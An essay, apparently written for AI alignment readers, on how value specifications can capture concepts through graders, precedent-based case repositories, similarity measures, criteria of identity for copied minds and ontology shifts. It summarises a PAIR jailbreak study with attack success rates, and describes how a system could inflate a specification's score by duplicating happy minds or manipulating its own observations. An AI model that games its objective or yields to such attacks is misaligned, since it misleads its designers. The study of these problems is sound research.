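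*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) shows how this affects unanimous verdicts. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and their answers were compared with the majority answer among 100 people. The models were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and disagreed with the majority on 29 of those, about 9%. Independent graders of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Some of the 29 items may have divided people, which would make the majority answer a weak standard. The task is also much simpler than applying a rule about harm, so the 9% figure doesn't apply to value specifications.

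The objection is stronger against He and colleagues' rewriting test, where all twelve verdicts came from one model instructed to use different strategies. If that model misunderstands "long-term risks", it may well do so under every strategy. Three or four of the strategies also accounted for most of the disagreement, so the twelve were less varied than their number suggests.

Disagreement between graders is more informative than agreement. If two graders give opposite verdicts on the same response, either one of them has departed from what the designers meant or the designers never settled the matter, and both are worth finding out. Graders can also share a misreading, so a team can check each rewritten rule against accepted cases of both kinds, including some that the original rule handled correctly. A sensible answer about storing vaccines contains no rhyme, so one such case would have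 shown that the song rule was wrong. Where no accepted verdict exists, somebody has to decide, and that decision can then serve as an accepted case for later ones.

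## Can decided cases settle what a concept means?

When designers decide a case that their concept had left open, they can add the decision to the specification as well as test a grader against it. The grader then uses the decision whenever a similar case comes up. For example, a team that has decided whether a car seller may keep quiet about a crash would use that decision, and others like it, to say what it means by honesty. The team would no longer need a definition that covers every kind of seller in advance.

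Courts in common-law countries have long used decided cases to work out what a concept means. In 1919 the US Supreme Court allowed the government to restrict speech that creates a "clear and present danger". The legal researcher Nicholas Caputo (2026) points out in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* that the phrase means little without the facts of the cases in which courts applied it. A judge in a new case looks for earlier ones that resemble it, then either follows them or identifies a difference that matters. Courts can also replace a test, as the Supreme Court did in 1969 when it adopted one about "imminent lawless action" instead.

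The moral counterpart is casuistry, which means reasoning about a hard case by comparing it with settled ones instead of deriving the answer from a theory. *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traces it to theologians and lawyers of the 14th to 17th centuries and notes that later critics, including Adam Smith, rejected it as open to manipulation. A clever reasoner can often find a settled case that resembles what they already want to do.

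Precedent also differs from Rawls's reflective equilibrium, in which people can reject a judgement about a case because it conflicts with a good principle. Under strict precedent, the person deciding a new case must follow the earlier decision even if they disagree with it.

### Building a case repository

Feng and colleagues propose that developers collect decided cases to guide AI systems alongside written principles. Their example is a chatbot that people ask for legal advice.

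They began with 33 seed cases, many of them from a Reddit forum for legal questions. In one, the owner of a mobile game company asks what its legal strategy should cover. The games are free, but the company sells items in them, shows advertisements, and collects and sells user data.

Next, 20 legal experts met online in six small workshops to discuss which responses to the seed cases were appropriate and what that depended on. They considered five kinds of response: a content warning, a refusal that recommends a professional, general advice, a specific answer that cites facts, and a follow-up question. For the game company, they named five dimensions: where it operates, whether its advertising partners also collect data, whether minors play, what kind of data it collects, and how its terms of service are worded.

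In the third step, GPT-4 receives a case, one dimension and a number n, and writes n new versions of the case that differ along that dimension. For the advertising partners, it wrote three versions: one where the partners collect no data, one where they collect data and keep it to themselves, and one where they share it with the company. This is an easy way to produce the closely matched cases that make good tests. However, varying one dimension at a time can't show how two dimensions interact. Sharing data might matter much more if the players are children, and people would have to judge a case with both features to find out.

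Finally, crowd workers rate each of the five responses from 1 to 5 for how appropriate it is, how likely it is to harm them, and how likely it is to harm others who ask the same question. They can also edit the generated cases, which helps remove nonsensical details. Feng and colleagues warn that a case makes a poor precedent if it lacks key details or people have no firm view about it. This is sensible, but it means the repository will have the fewest cases where the concept is least settled and a team most needs decisions.

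*Case Repositories* describes a procedure and doesn't test whether a model behaves better with the finished collection. The researchers were still looking for a way to tell when they had enough judgements.

Caputo, who has since worked with members of the group, objects to the second step because, if experts choose the dimensions, the repository records only distinctions they already considered important. He would have a language model vary the cases more freely and let the public discuss which differences matter. The experts' role is easy to defend for legal advice, since most people don't know that privacy law varies between American states. The objection is stronger for a concept like happiness, on which no profession has comparable authority.

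### Do precedents work better than guidelines?

Two members of the same group did test a system that decides by precedent. The method of Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, has three steps:

1. **Retrieve.** An embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers, represents every case as a point. A program finds the 15 past cases closest to the new one.
2. **Select.** A person or a language model marks each of these as a precedent or as not applicable.
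3. **Decide.** The program adopts the most common decision among the chosen precedents. If there is a tie, it picks the tied decision whose precedent is closest to the new case.

They compared this with the usual approach, in which the person or model reads written guidelines and gives a verdict. One task was to decide whether to keep or remove comments from three Reddit communities, and the moderators' actual decisions counted as correct. The other was to rate the toxicity of a social media post from 1 to 5, as one of two groups of people would. Everyone in both groups had seen toxic posts, but only one group had been the target of them. The correct answer was the group's average rating, rounded to a whole number.

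The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy precedents added, both for the 95 human participants and for GPT-4 Turbo.

| Whose verdicts the task was to match | Gain for people | Gain for GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| r/Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| r/Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole (advice on personal conflicts) | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |
| People who had seen toxic posts but not been targets | 16.7 | 23.6 |
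| People who had seen toxic posts and been targets | 19.1 | 20.8 |

These gains are large, but the human figures for the Reddit communities come from very few cases. Participants judged comments in batches of ten, and r/Coronavirus had only one batch.

The comparison also favours precedents because they contained information that the guidelines lacked. In the toxicity task, both groups' raters worked from the same guidelines, which therefore couldn't show how the groups differed, while the precedents included each group's own past ratings. The experiment shows that past decisions contain a good deal of information about a group's standards that its written rules leave out, but not that a case works better than a rule containing the same information.

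Chen and Zhang also asked the human participants for their own verdicts after they had looked through the precedents. In the four groups where precedents had helped, these verdicts were not significantly more accurate than verdicts based on guidelines. Accuracy improved only when the program derived the verdict from the precedents participants had selected. People were apparently better at recognising relevant cases than at drawing conclusions from them. In r/AmItheAsshole the pattern reversed, and participants' own verdicts beat those based on guidelines by 20 points. Chen and Zhang suggest that this community's tolerance of doubtful posts may explain the difference.

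A system that selects precedents can still be manipulated, as casuistry was. GPT-4 Turbo's input included each past decision when it assessed whether the case was relevant, so it could have selected cases that supported the verdict it was already likely to give. A simple test would be to hide the decisions until the cases have been selected.

### Short principles with examples

Caputo recommends using written principles to set out what matters and decided cases to give those principles content. In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried something close to this in safety training. They compared a long, detailed set of safety rules with a short instruction (such as to reflect on social norms and the law) accompanied by illustrative cases.

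They fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models on reasoning about 500 harmful requests, using either the long rules or the cases to produce the reasoning. They then attacked the models with PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting a harmful request until the target complies.

| Model | Attack success before training | After training with long rules | After training with cases |
|---|---|---|---|
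| Llama 3 8B | 44.4% | 38.0% | 30.5% |
| Deepthought-8B | 84.0% | 79.9% | 78.6% |

Models trained with cases also lost less helpfulness on safe requests. Jin and colleagues think long rules can make a model give too much weight to alarming words, so that it refuses a question about how to "eliminate jobs" at a company.

The results for Llama 3 8B were much less encouraging when the long rules or the cases were simply put in the prompt. The attack success rate rose from 44% with neither to 78% with the long rules and 72% with the cases.

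It isn't clear how much of the advantage came from the cases, because the version with cases also had far shorter rules. A third version, with short rules and no cases, would separate the two effects. Jin and colleagues also tested the trained models rather than the specification itself.

All these experiments used models much weaker than today's best. GPT-4 Turbo had to assess precedents one at a time because Chen and Zhang couldn't fit them all into its context window. A current model could read them together, along with the guidelines, and might use both better. It might also infer so much about a community from a short description that the precedents add little.

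### Measuring similarity

Reasoning from precedent requires a way to tell which cases are alike. The philosopher Martin Peterson (2017) gives an unusually exact account of this, building on Peter Gärdenfors's idea of conceptual spaces, in which each case is a point and each dimension is a way cases can differ.

Peterson applies the idea to five principles for the ethics of technology, concerning costs and benefits, precaution, sustainability, autonomy and fairness. Each principle has a paradigm case, a situation to which it clearly applies. A new case falls under the principle whose paradigm case is nearest. This divides the space into Voronoi regions, in which every location goes with the closest of a given set of points, as Lokhorst (2018) explains in *Martin Peterson*, a review of Peterson's book.

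The method also works for a single concept with a positive and a negative paradigm case. For honesty, for example, a team might score car sellers from 0 to 10 on two dimensions.

| Seller | Falsehood in what he says | False impression he leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers that the car was in a crash (paradigm of honesty) | 0 | 0 |
| Knows about the crash and denies it (paradigm of dishonesty) | 10 | 10 |
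| Answers every question truthfully but never mentions the crash | 0 | 8 |

If x and y are two cases, and w₁ and w₂ are the weights of the dimensions, the distance between them is

d(x, y) = √(w₁(x₁ − y₁)² + w₂(x₂ − y₂)²)

With both weights at 1, the silent seller is 8 away from the honest seller and √(10² + 2²), or about 10.2, from the dishonest one, so the method classifies him as honest. Next, we count the false impression twice as much.

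| Weight of the false impression (w₂) | Distance to the honest seller | Distance to the dishonest seller | Verdict on the silent seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 10.2 | Honest |
| 2 | 11.3 | 10.4 | Dishonest |

The verdict changes when 64w₂ exceeds 100 + 4w₂, which happens when w₂ is above about 1.67. The facts about the seller and the two paradigm cases stay the same. The disagreement about him is now only about the value of w₂, which makes it easier to discuss but doesn't settle it.

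A team could estimate the weights by asking people how similar pairs of sellers are and finding the weights that best reproduce their answers. Adding more decided cases would also help. If the team decides that the silent seller is dishonest and adds him as another paradigm, sellers like him will fall into his region under either weighting.

The retrieval step in *Case Law Grounding* relies on a similar distance, but in a space that nobody designed for this purpose. A general embedding model might put two stories about car sales close together because both are about cars, even if the seller lies in only one of them. The selection step is partly meant to catch such mistakes, but it can't recover a good precedent that the program never retrieved.

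Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) argue that an AI system must represent the world in a human-like way to conform to human values. This is probably too strong for specifications in general, since a specification that judged similarity very differently from humans would be fine if all its verdicts were right. The claim is more convincing for a system that extends precedents to new cases by similarity, because errors in measuring similarity become errors in its verdicts.

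In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes made a terrible comparison when he upheld compulsory sterilisation by likening it to compulsory vaccination. Both are medical procedures that a state imposes for a supposed public benefit, but sterilisation takes far more from the person. According to Caputo, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks Holmes relied on a very general principle of public welfare and failed to check it against other relevant cases.

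### Any set of decided cases fits many rules

Suppose the five dimensions for the game company were yes-or-no questions. They would distinguish 2⁵ = 32 kinds of company. A rule that classifies a specific legal answer as appropriate or inappropriate for each kind could take any of 2³² forms, or about 4.3 billion. If the experts decide 20 of the 32 kinds, 2¹² = 4,096 rules still fit their decisions. For each undecided kind, exactly half of those rules make the answer appropriate and half make it inappropriate. Without a reason to prefer certain rules, we can't infer anything about the other 12 kinds from the 20 decisions.

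Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) presents a more radical version of the problem. In its example, a person has never added a number as large as 57. Kripke defines a function called "quus", which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise, so all her earlier sums fit both functions. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that she had always meant quus by "plus", and that the answer faithful to her past usage is therefore 5.

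Goodman's "grue" raises doubts about what our evidence lets us predict, whereas Kripke's sceptic doubts that there was any fact about what the speaker meant. Similarly, the designers' past use of "happy" may not determine whether the word covers a person whom a machine has altered to be content with very little. In that case, even a learner with perfect access to the designers' minds wouldn't find the answer there.

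We could reply that learners don't treat all rules as equally likely. For instance, *Conceptual Spaces for Cognitive Architectures* (2017) explains that the nearest-paradigm method produces only convex regions, where any case lying between two cases in a region also belongs to that region. This excludes most patchwork rules, but it doesn't determine the weights, since both weightings in the honesty example divide the sellers into convex regions.

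Recording reasons with verdicts gives a learner more information. In an example from Hart that Caputo discusses, a father shows his son how to behave in church by taking off his hat as he enters. The boy can't tell from the act alone which features to copy, such as which hand his father used. If his father adds that this is how people show respect there, the hand clearly doesn't matter. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin similarly held that a practice makes sense in light of the value it serves. Some people show piety by covering their heads in prayer and others by uncovering them, so a list of examples without the value would look contradictory.

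Sunstein is more cautious about general values. He thinks people can usually agree on particular cases and on modest principles close to those cases, but he accepts that analogy depends on some theory of which similarities matter. A written reason doesn't fully answer Kripke's sceptic either, since a grader could interpret a word in it, such as "respect", in more than one way.

Kripke finds a different answer in Wittgenstein, one that relies on the speaker's community rather than on a fact about the speaker alone. Other people treat her as meaning addition as long as her answers generally agree with theirs, and correct her when they don't. This is the most useful reply for designers, because it implies that a repository needs people who continue to decide new cases and correct the grader. But they can correct the grader only after it has given a verdict, which may be too late if a powerful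 system has already acted on it.

### Keeping test cases apart

A case that helps define a concept can't also show whether a system has learned it. In the geometric method, for example, each paradigm case is at distance 0 from itself, so the method classifies it correctly under any positive weights. Both versions of the honesty example classify the two paradigm sellers correctly, although they disagree about the third. A grader that retrieves precedents will likewise do well on any case already in its repository, because it can look up the answer.

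Testers therefore have to hold back some decided cases. Chen and Zhang used a random 10% of the data for each group as precedents and another 10% for evaluation. This works for separate Reddit comments, but a random split would be a mistake for a repository like the one Feng and colleagues describe, because versions of the same seed case would end up on both sides. The grader could then pass by copying the verdict from a near-duplicate.

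The safer method is to hold back whole families, each consisting of a seed case and all its variations. Suppose a team holds back 8 of the 33 seeds and tests the grader on 15 variations of each, and the grader gets all 120 right. If the 120 cases were independent, the 95% upper bound on the grader's error rate would be about 2.5%. But variations of the same seed are not independent, so the bound could be as high as 31%, the figure for eight independent cases with no errors.

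A deeper objection to this kind of test is that if decisions define the concept, a held-out case seems to have no right answer until someone decides it, so it's unclear what the grader is supposed to get right. The best reply is that the panel has decided the case, but the grader hasn't seen the decision. The test measures whether the grader extends the earlier decisions the way the panel does. For the test to be fair, the panel has to decide before it sees the grader's verdict, since it may otherwise go along with that verdict.

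Each test case can serve this purpose only for a while. When a grader fails one, the team will naturally add it to the repository as a defining case, and will then need a new test case to replace it. The team should also test on recent decisions, since a community's standards can change and old precedents may no longer reflect them.

### Whose verdicts count?

A repository contains the judgements of particular people, and someone has to choose those people. In *Case Law Grounding*, the right rating for a toxic post can differ between people who have been targets of abuse and people who haven't. For the Reddit comments, the paper uses moderators' decisions to represent the community's standards, but Chen and Zhang cite earlier research showing that moderators don't always decide as their users expect.

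A vote gives the majority's answer. For Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic asked about 1,000 people to propose and vote on principles for a model, and derived 75 principles from their votes. Caputo points out that the participants included two groups that disagreed on some questions, such as whether AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities. He notes that the final document left out the smaller group's values, and proposes higher-level principles that protect minority views, much as constitutional rights limit what a legislature can do. This would help, but people also disagree about which views deserve that protection.

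*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) proposes a "moral graph", in which people vote on values instead of verdicts. Participants describe values that guide them, then say which of two values is wiser in a particular context. If they widely agree, the graph gets an arrow from the other value to the one they chose. People who disagree about a verdict might still agree about which value is wiser, although the outcome depends on who takes part.

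Sunstein argues that people with different principles can often accept the same decision for different reasons, which he calls incompletely theorised agreement. A more modest hope, then, is a repository of verdicts that all the relevant groups share. Caputo suggests looking for such verdicts by showing the same case to people who have chosen different principles.

This is a good way to find cases people agree on, but the agreement may not extend to new ones. Suppose one group thinks honesty means saying nothing false, while another thinks it means leaving no false impression. Both groups will call the seller who volunteers the crash honest and the one who denies it dishonest. They would both accept a repository containing only those two decisions, but they would disagree about a seller who kept quiet. If the team records each group's reasons along with its verdicts, it can predict that disagreement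 and decide, before such a case arises, which group the grader should follow.

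## What if it is unclear what counts as the same thing?

Even a grader that classifies every case correctly can get a total wrong. Suppose a library has two copies of *Emma* and one of *Persuasion*. All three objects are books, but the library has either two books or three, depending on whether two copies of a novel are the same book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity*, the philosopher Michael Dummett allowed that a person can know when to say "this is a book" without knowing when to say "this is the same book as that".

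That person lacks a criterion of identity, a rule that says when x and y are one and the same thing of a given kind. Gottlob Frege brought the idea into philosophy in 1884 with an example about lines:

the direction of line a is the direction of line b exactly when a and b are parallel

The rule uses a relation between lines, which are easier to compare, to explain when two directions are the same. In the passage Yablo (2008) quotes, Frege says that we obtain the concept of direction by treating "parallel" as a kind of "equals". He explained sameness of number in a similar way. The number of forks on a table is the number of knives exactly when the forks and knives can be paired off with none left over, which a waiter can check without counting either.

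The relation in such a rule has to be an equivalence relation, which means it meets three conditions. Everything has the relation to itself (reflexivity). If x has it to y, then y has it to x (symmetry). If x has it to y and y has it to z, then x has it to z (transitivity). Such a relation sorts things into separate groups, and the total is the number of groups. For example, if we group four horizontal lines and two vertical ones by whether they are parallel, we get two groups, so the lines have two directions between them.

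### Quine's demand and Geach's general term

W. V. Quine's slogan "no entity without identity" means, as Greimann (2018) explains, that we must reject entities whose identity is ill-defined. Quine used it against merely possible things. In *On What There Is* (1948), he asks how many possible men are standing in an empty doorway, and whether the possible fat man is the same as the possible bald man. Since there seems to be no way to decide, he sees no sense in talking about possible men.

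It is reasonable to demand a rule for when two things are the same from any specification that counts things. If a specification rewards a system for each culture it preserves, the score is undefined until someone decides whether two neighbouring valleys have one culture or two. But the demand is too strict for a specification that only classifies, because a grader can recognise cruelty without knowing whether an hour of bullying is one cruel act or twenty.

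Peter Geach held that a judgement of sameness makes no sense without a general term, as in "the same person" or "the same ship" (quoted in Perry, 2020, *Relative Identity and Number*). He also made the stronger claim that x and y can be the same thing of one kind and different things of another. For example, one person may be two passengers (*Relative Identity*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2002). If a woman takes two delayed flights in a year, an airline that compensates every delayed passenger pays her twice, while one that compensates every delayed person pays her once.

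On the standard view of identity, Geach's description is a contradiction, because "the same person as" means "a person and identical to", and nothing can be distinct from itself. Defenders of that view could say that the airline is really counting journeys. The dispute is still open, but a team can usually ignore it, because the team has to name the kind of thing it is counting whichever side is right.

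Preserving a thing or keeping a promise about it also depends on deciding what counts as the same thing. Philosophers in antiquity argued about whether a ship remained the same after its keepers had replaced all its planks. Thomas Hobbes added a second ship, built from the discarded planks. A system told to preserve the original could maintain either ship, and someone who had promised to lend it would not know which to hand over. Conservationists who cross the last animals of a species with a close relative likewise need to know whether the offspring belong to the species they promised to save.

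### One happy mind, three copies

Suppose a specification assigns value by the number of happy people, and a computer is running one happy mind. The operators start two exact copies in identical virtual surroundings, so all three have the same thoughts at the same time. We can call the three runs a, b and c. Two rival criteria in Frege's form give different counts of happy people.

| Run x and run y are the same mind exactly when... | Groups | Happy minds |
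|---|---|---|
| they go through the same sequence of mental states | {a, b, c} | 1 |
| they are the same physical process | {a}, {b}, {c} | 3 |

In *Quantity of experience*, Nick Bostrom (2006) considers whether two brains in exactly the same state have one experience between them, which he calls Unification, or two experiences that are indistinguishable from the inside, which he calls Duplication. He separates this from the question of how many people there are, since one person might have two such experiences at once. A specification that values "happy people" therefore has to make clear whether it counts people or experiences.

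Bostrom defends Duplication mainly because of what Unification would imply for ethics. If someone copies a brain in severe pain, Unification implies that the copy adds no pain, so pain would be no reason to object to the copying. Under Unification, torturing a person would also add no pain if an exact copy of the resulting brain state existed somewhere else. In an infinite universe, which Bostrom thinks quite likely, random processes would produce every possible human brain state somewhere. No action could then add any experience, and a specification that used Unification would give every action the same score.

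His other argument concerns evidence. Our measurement of 2.7 K for the cosmic background radiation is evidence of its temperature because, if 2.7 K is correct, far more observers will get that reading than will get 3.1 K by mistake. Under Unification, each exact experience occurs only once, however many brains have it, so misleading readings would be as frequent as accurate ones and the measurement would not be evidence of the temperature.

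Arnold Zuboff was the only explicit defender of Unification Bostrom found. He imagined two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, with surgeons swapping their parts one at a time. If you are one of the brains, no single swap moves you across the table, yet by the end you are on the other side. Zuboff concluded that you must have been on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that each brain has its own experience throughout, whichever one we say has moved.

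Bostrom's argument is stronger, though it is more convincing for pain than for happiness. Many people who would object to copying a torture victim would hesitate to say that running a contented mind three times is three times as good. An infinite universe is also a problem for Duplication, because adding three happy experiences to an infinite total leaves the total infinite.

A system could also exploit each criterion in a different way. Under Duplication, it could raise its score by running the same happy mind a million times. Under Unification, exact copies would add nothing to the score, but copies with trivial differences would count separately, so the system could raise its score by giving each copy slightly different wallpaper. It could also delete two of three exact copies without lowering its score.

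Choosing Duplication doesn't guarantee a whole number of experiences either. Bostrom imagines splitting a computer in two by inserting insulation along the middle of every wire and component. At the start there is one computer and one stream of experience, and at the end there are two of each. The insulation can go in one component at a time, or start out so thin that it lets some signals through. He argues that in some of these cases, the number of identical experiences is a fraction.

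### Parfit's divided patient

A harder problem arises when one person becomes two who go on to lead different lives. In a case that Derek Parfit (1971), in *Personal Identity*, adapts from David Wiggins, surgeons divide a patient's brain and put each half into a new body. Both people who wake up have the patient's character and seem to remember her life. Parfit considers three answers to the question of what happened to her:

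1. **She did not survive.** But most of us would agree that she would survive a transplant of her whole brain, and people have survived with half their brain destroyed. She should therefore survive if the surgeons transplanted one half and destroyed the other. It is hard to see how a second successful transplant could kill her.
2. **She is one of the two.** But the halves are exactly alike, so nothing could make her one of them instead of the other.
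3. **She is both.** But the two could live at opposite ends of the earth and fail to recognise each other if they met. They are different people, and she can't be identical to each of them without their being identical to one another.

Parfit suggests that the question may have no answer, just as there may be no answer to whether England was the same nation after 1066. He thinks this doesn't matter, because the patient's relation to each of the two resulting people contains everything that matters in ordinary survival. Regarding the operation as death would be like regarding a drug that doubled the patient's lifespan as death. The only difference is that the extra years run at the same time as the others.

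Parfit thinks psychological continuity is most of what matters, and he argues that most of the relations it involves come in degrees, whereas identity is all or nothing. His later essay *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters* distinguishes connectedness from continuity. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention. Continuity is an overlapping chain of such links, each of which is strong enough.

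Suppose a woman keeps 70% of her memories, plans and traits over any decade, and a link between two times is strong enough if at least 50% remain. At age 70 she is continuous with herself at 30, because each decade in between meets that threshold. But only 0.7⁴, or about 24%, of the memories, plans and traits she had at 30 remain, so the direct connection is weak.

### Replies to Parfit

David Lewis tried to keep the ideas that identity matters and that psychological continuity matters. He held that two people existed before the operation and shared a single body and mind until the surgeons separated them. We normally count them as one because they don't yet differ. Each survives as one of the two who wake up.

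Parfit answers that this doesn't show that identity matters. Before the operation, Left, one of Lewis's two people, is psychologically continuous with the later life of the other, Right, as well as with her own. If psychological continuity is what matters in Left's survival, Right's later life gives Left what matters, even though it isn't Left's life. This reply succeeds against Lewis's claim that identity and psychological continuity both matter. Lewis's account could still serve as a way of counting people, but an odd one, since the number of people in a room could depend on whether an operation takes place next year.

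Another reply is that a person survives as whoever is the best candidate to be her, and ceases to exist if two candidates tie. This gives a definite answer, but in simple versions her survival depends on what happened to the other half of her brain. Parfit also admits that he can't disprove the belief that questions about personal identity always have an answer. Someone who holds that belief can insist that the patient is one of the two, even if nobody could find out which.

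| Position | What a specification would value | How it would treat the division |
|---|---|---|
| Identity matters and a tie ends the person | The same person's continued existence | One person lost, two new people |
| Lewis | The continued existence of each person | Nobody lost |
| Parfit | Psychological continuity and connectedness | Nothing that matters in survival lost |

Parfit's position leaves some practical questions open. Suppose a company had promised the patient £1,000 in compensation. Both people who wake up have the relation to her that matters. Paying £1,000 to each doubles the company's debt, while paying £500 to each gives neither of them what the patient was promised.

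Parfit also drew conclusions about moral theory, including that the separateness of persons is less important than many philosophers think. In *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters*, Bastian Steuwer (2020) disputes the inference from what matters in survival to these conclusions. If he is right, designers could accept Parfit's account of survival and still keep a rule against harming one person to benefit another, though they would need a way of telling people apart to apply it.

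Deleting two of the three copies could also reduce happiness without threatening survival. If the operators delete the two straight after the copying, the original mind still has a continuation with all its memories, so on Parfit's view its survival is not at risk. But if Duplication is true, the deletion ends two streams of happy experience. A specification that values only survival would permit the deletion, while one that values the amount of happiness would count it as a loss.

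### Testing verdicts of "same" and "different"

A team can check whether a set of verdicts fits any criterion of identity without knowing which criterion is right. It collects descriptions of several things, names the kind of thing they are, and asks people whether each pair counts as the same thing of that kind. It then asks the grader the same questions.

The first check is symmetry. If a grader judges that the restored ship is the same as the original, it should also judge that the original is the same as the restored ship. The second check is transitivity, which involves three things at a time. There are eight possible combinations of verdicts on the pairs among A, B and C, and three are inconsistent because two pairs are judged "same" and the third "different". Ten things make 45 pairs, or 90 questions if the team asks about each pair in both orders, and 120 triples to check.

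These checks show whether accepted verdicts can serve as a standard. If people's verdicts are consistent and the grader's differ from them, the team can look for the fault as with any other accepted case. The checks can't show that a criterion is the intended one, because a grader that called everything the same, or everything different, would pass both.

If people's verdicts are inconsistent, the team should first check whether they had different kinds of thing in mind for different questions. Suppose a sculptor makes a statue from a piece of clay, squashes it and makes another statue from the same clay. People might say that the first statue is the same thing as the clay, and that the clay is the same thing as the second statue, but that the two statues are different. Asking only about "the same statue", or only about "the same piece of clay", removes the conflict. Naming the kind doesn't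 help with Parfit's patient, because people may well say that she is the same person as each of the two who wake up and that those two are different people.

A series of small changes causes a similar conflict. Koslicki (2020), in *Essence and Identity*, quotes Quine's complaint that "you can change anything to anything by easy stages". Suppose a ship has 100 planks and its keepers replace one a day, so that there are 101 stages, including the original ship. People judge each stage to be the same ship as the next, but judge the first and last to be different ships. By transitivity, the 100 verdicts of "same" imply that the first and last stages are the same ship. Every criterion of identity must therefore disagree with at least one of the 101 verdicts.

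A single mismatch with these verdicts doesn't by itself count against the specification, because no criterion of identity can match them all. One grader might call all the stages the same ship, while another might call the ship a new one from the fiftieth replacement onwards. Both match 100 of the 101 verdicts, although they disagree about 2,550 of the 5,050 possible pairs of stages. A grader that matched all 101 would not be following any criterion of identity, so the team couldn't rely on it to count ships. If a grader called 40 of the neighbouring pairs different, it would have far more than the one unavoidable mismatch, and the team would have good reason to investigate.

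These conflicts can arise in just two steps, so vague boundaries don't always explain them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a new sandal and a worn one, each with a strap and a sole. If a sandal remains the same sandal when one part is replaced, the worn sandal survives getting the new sandal's strap and then its sole. But the result consists entirely of the new sandal's parts, and most people would say that someone had taken the new sandal apart and put it back together.

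The same conflict could arise with people. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes gradually replacing parts of a brain with technology, and also scanning a brain and loading the result into a computer. Someone might accept every small replacement as survival but deny that the scanned version is the same person, even if the two processes produced identical systems.

### Stipulate, measure or defer

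**Stipulating a criterion** gives definite totals and makes the specification easy to test. A museum could decide that a 100-plank ship remains the original as long as at least half its planks are original. A system that valued the original ship but gave no weight to plank replacement itself would then treat the first 50 replacements as harmless and the next one as the destruction of the ship. This may be good enough for a ship, but Parfit's objection to stipulation is much stronger for people. He argues that if the patient's identity is up to us, it would be absurd for her to regard the operation as death merely because we had chosen to say that she was neither of the two resulting people.

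**Valuing a relation that comes in degrees** avoids the sharp cut-off, because each replaced plank reduces the value only a little. For people, such a specification could value connectedness, but it might then give less weight to the distant future. In the earlier example, when the woman was 30, her welfare at 70 would count for about 24% as much as her welfare at the time. Parfit thinks it need not be irrational for her to care less about that future. But he denies that saving for old age is any less in her self-interest, because self-interest gives equal weight to every part of her life. Designers who want a system to look after people's whole lives should therefore not weight welfare by connectedness.

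Treating sameness as a matter of degree can also help with counting. In a puzzle from Geach, a cat with 1,000 hairs sits on a mat, and the cat minus any one hair seems to be a cat too. A specification that assigns value to the number of happy cats might therefore count 1,001 cats on the mat. Lewis proposes counting things that are almost identical as one. Almost-identity isn't transitive, so this works only when the things to count are well separated, as ordinary cats are. It would fail for a long series of minds, each slightly different from the last.

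**Deferring to people** is the safest choice when the verdicts conflict and a lot depends on the answer. Parfit notes that very few of the problem cases arise, so a system that asked about each one would rarely have to stop. That would change if copying minds became easy, because a system could make a million copies before anyone had decided how to count them. The system would therefore have to ask before making a copy, because if it asked only when adding up the score, people would be deciding the moral status of copies that already existed.

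## Does the concept survive a change in the system's picture of the world?

A specification refers to things in a system's model of the world, such as people, smiles or atoms. If the system learns a better model, those things may no longer appear in it. The things and states that a model contains are its ontology, and ontology identification is the task of finding which of them the designers' concepts refer to.

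### The diamond example

Soares explains the problem with a deliberately simple goal: producing diamond. The programmers think in terms of atoms, so they label each training outcome with the number of carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. They also examine the system's first model of the world and write a tool that finds the atoms in it. Later the system develops nuclear physics. Its new model has protons, neutrons and electrons but no separate entry for atoms, so the tool finds no carbon.

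The system keeps running without reporting an error. Under the new physics, no outcome seems to contain diamond, so all outcomes tie, and the small probability the system still gives the old physics determines what it does. Suppose it gives nuclear physics a probability of 99.9% and the old atomic model 0.1%. An ordinary diamond press would make 10 units of diamond under either theory, but the tool counts them only under the old one, so the press has an expected score of 0.001 × 10 = 0.01. A second plan would make nothing under nuclear physics and 20 units if atoms were fundamental. Its expected score is 0.001 × 20 = 0.02, so the system chooses it over the press.

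A chemist would immediately identify the nuclei with six protons as the carbon atoms. Soares treats finding a general method for making such identifications as an open problem. He suggests that the system could return to the observations behind its training data, use the new model to work out what the programmers had labelled, and reattach the labels. He expects this to require a better understanding of models with several levels, because people describe most of their goals at a higher level than atoms.

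Well-being is a harder case than diamond, because the concept of carbon can be translated exactly into the terms of nuclear physics, while nobody has an equally exact account of which patterns of brain activity amount to contentment.

A language model that grades written descriptions avoids part of the problem, since the word "diamond" stays the same when theories of physics improve. The remaining difficulty is in producing the description. If a system plans using its own world model and then reports "the patient is well", the grader's verdict is only as reliable as the system's method of identifying patients and their health in that model.

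### De Blanc's translation between models

Soares credits the problem to de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), which also proposes a way to carry a goal from one model to another. Designers could avoid translation by defining the goal over the system's inputs, which stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about the outside world, and a system may manipulate a signal that only stands in for it. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) cites a similar argument by Ring and Orseau that agents would deliberately distort their own observations. The paper proposes defining the goal over a model that the agent learns, which makes the translation problem unavoidable.

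De Blanc's method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a new state with certain probabilities, and that state produces an observation. Let U(t) be the value that the designers gave to each state t of the old model. De Blanc looks for a map φ that turns each state s of the new model into a probability distribution over old states. The value of s is then

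U₁(s) = Σ φ(t | s) U(t)

where the sum runs over the old states.

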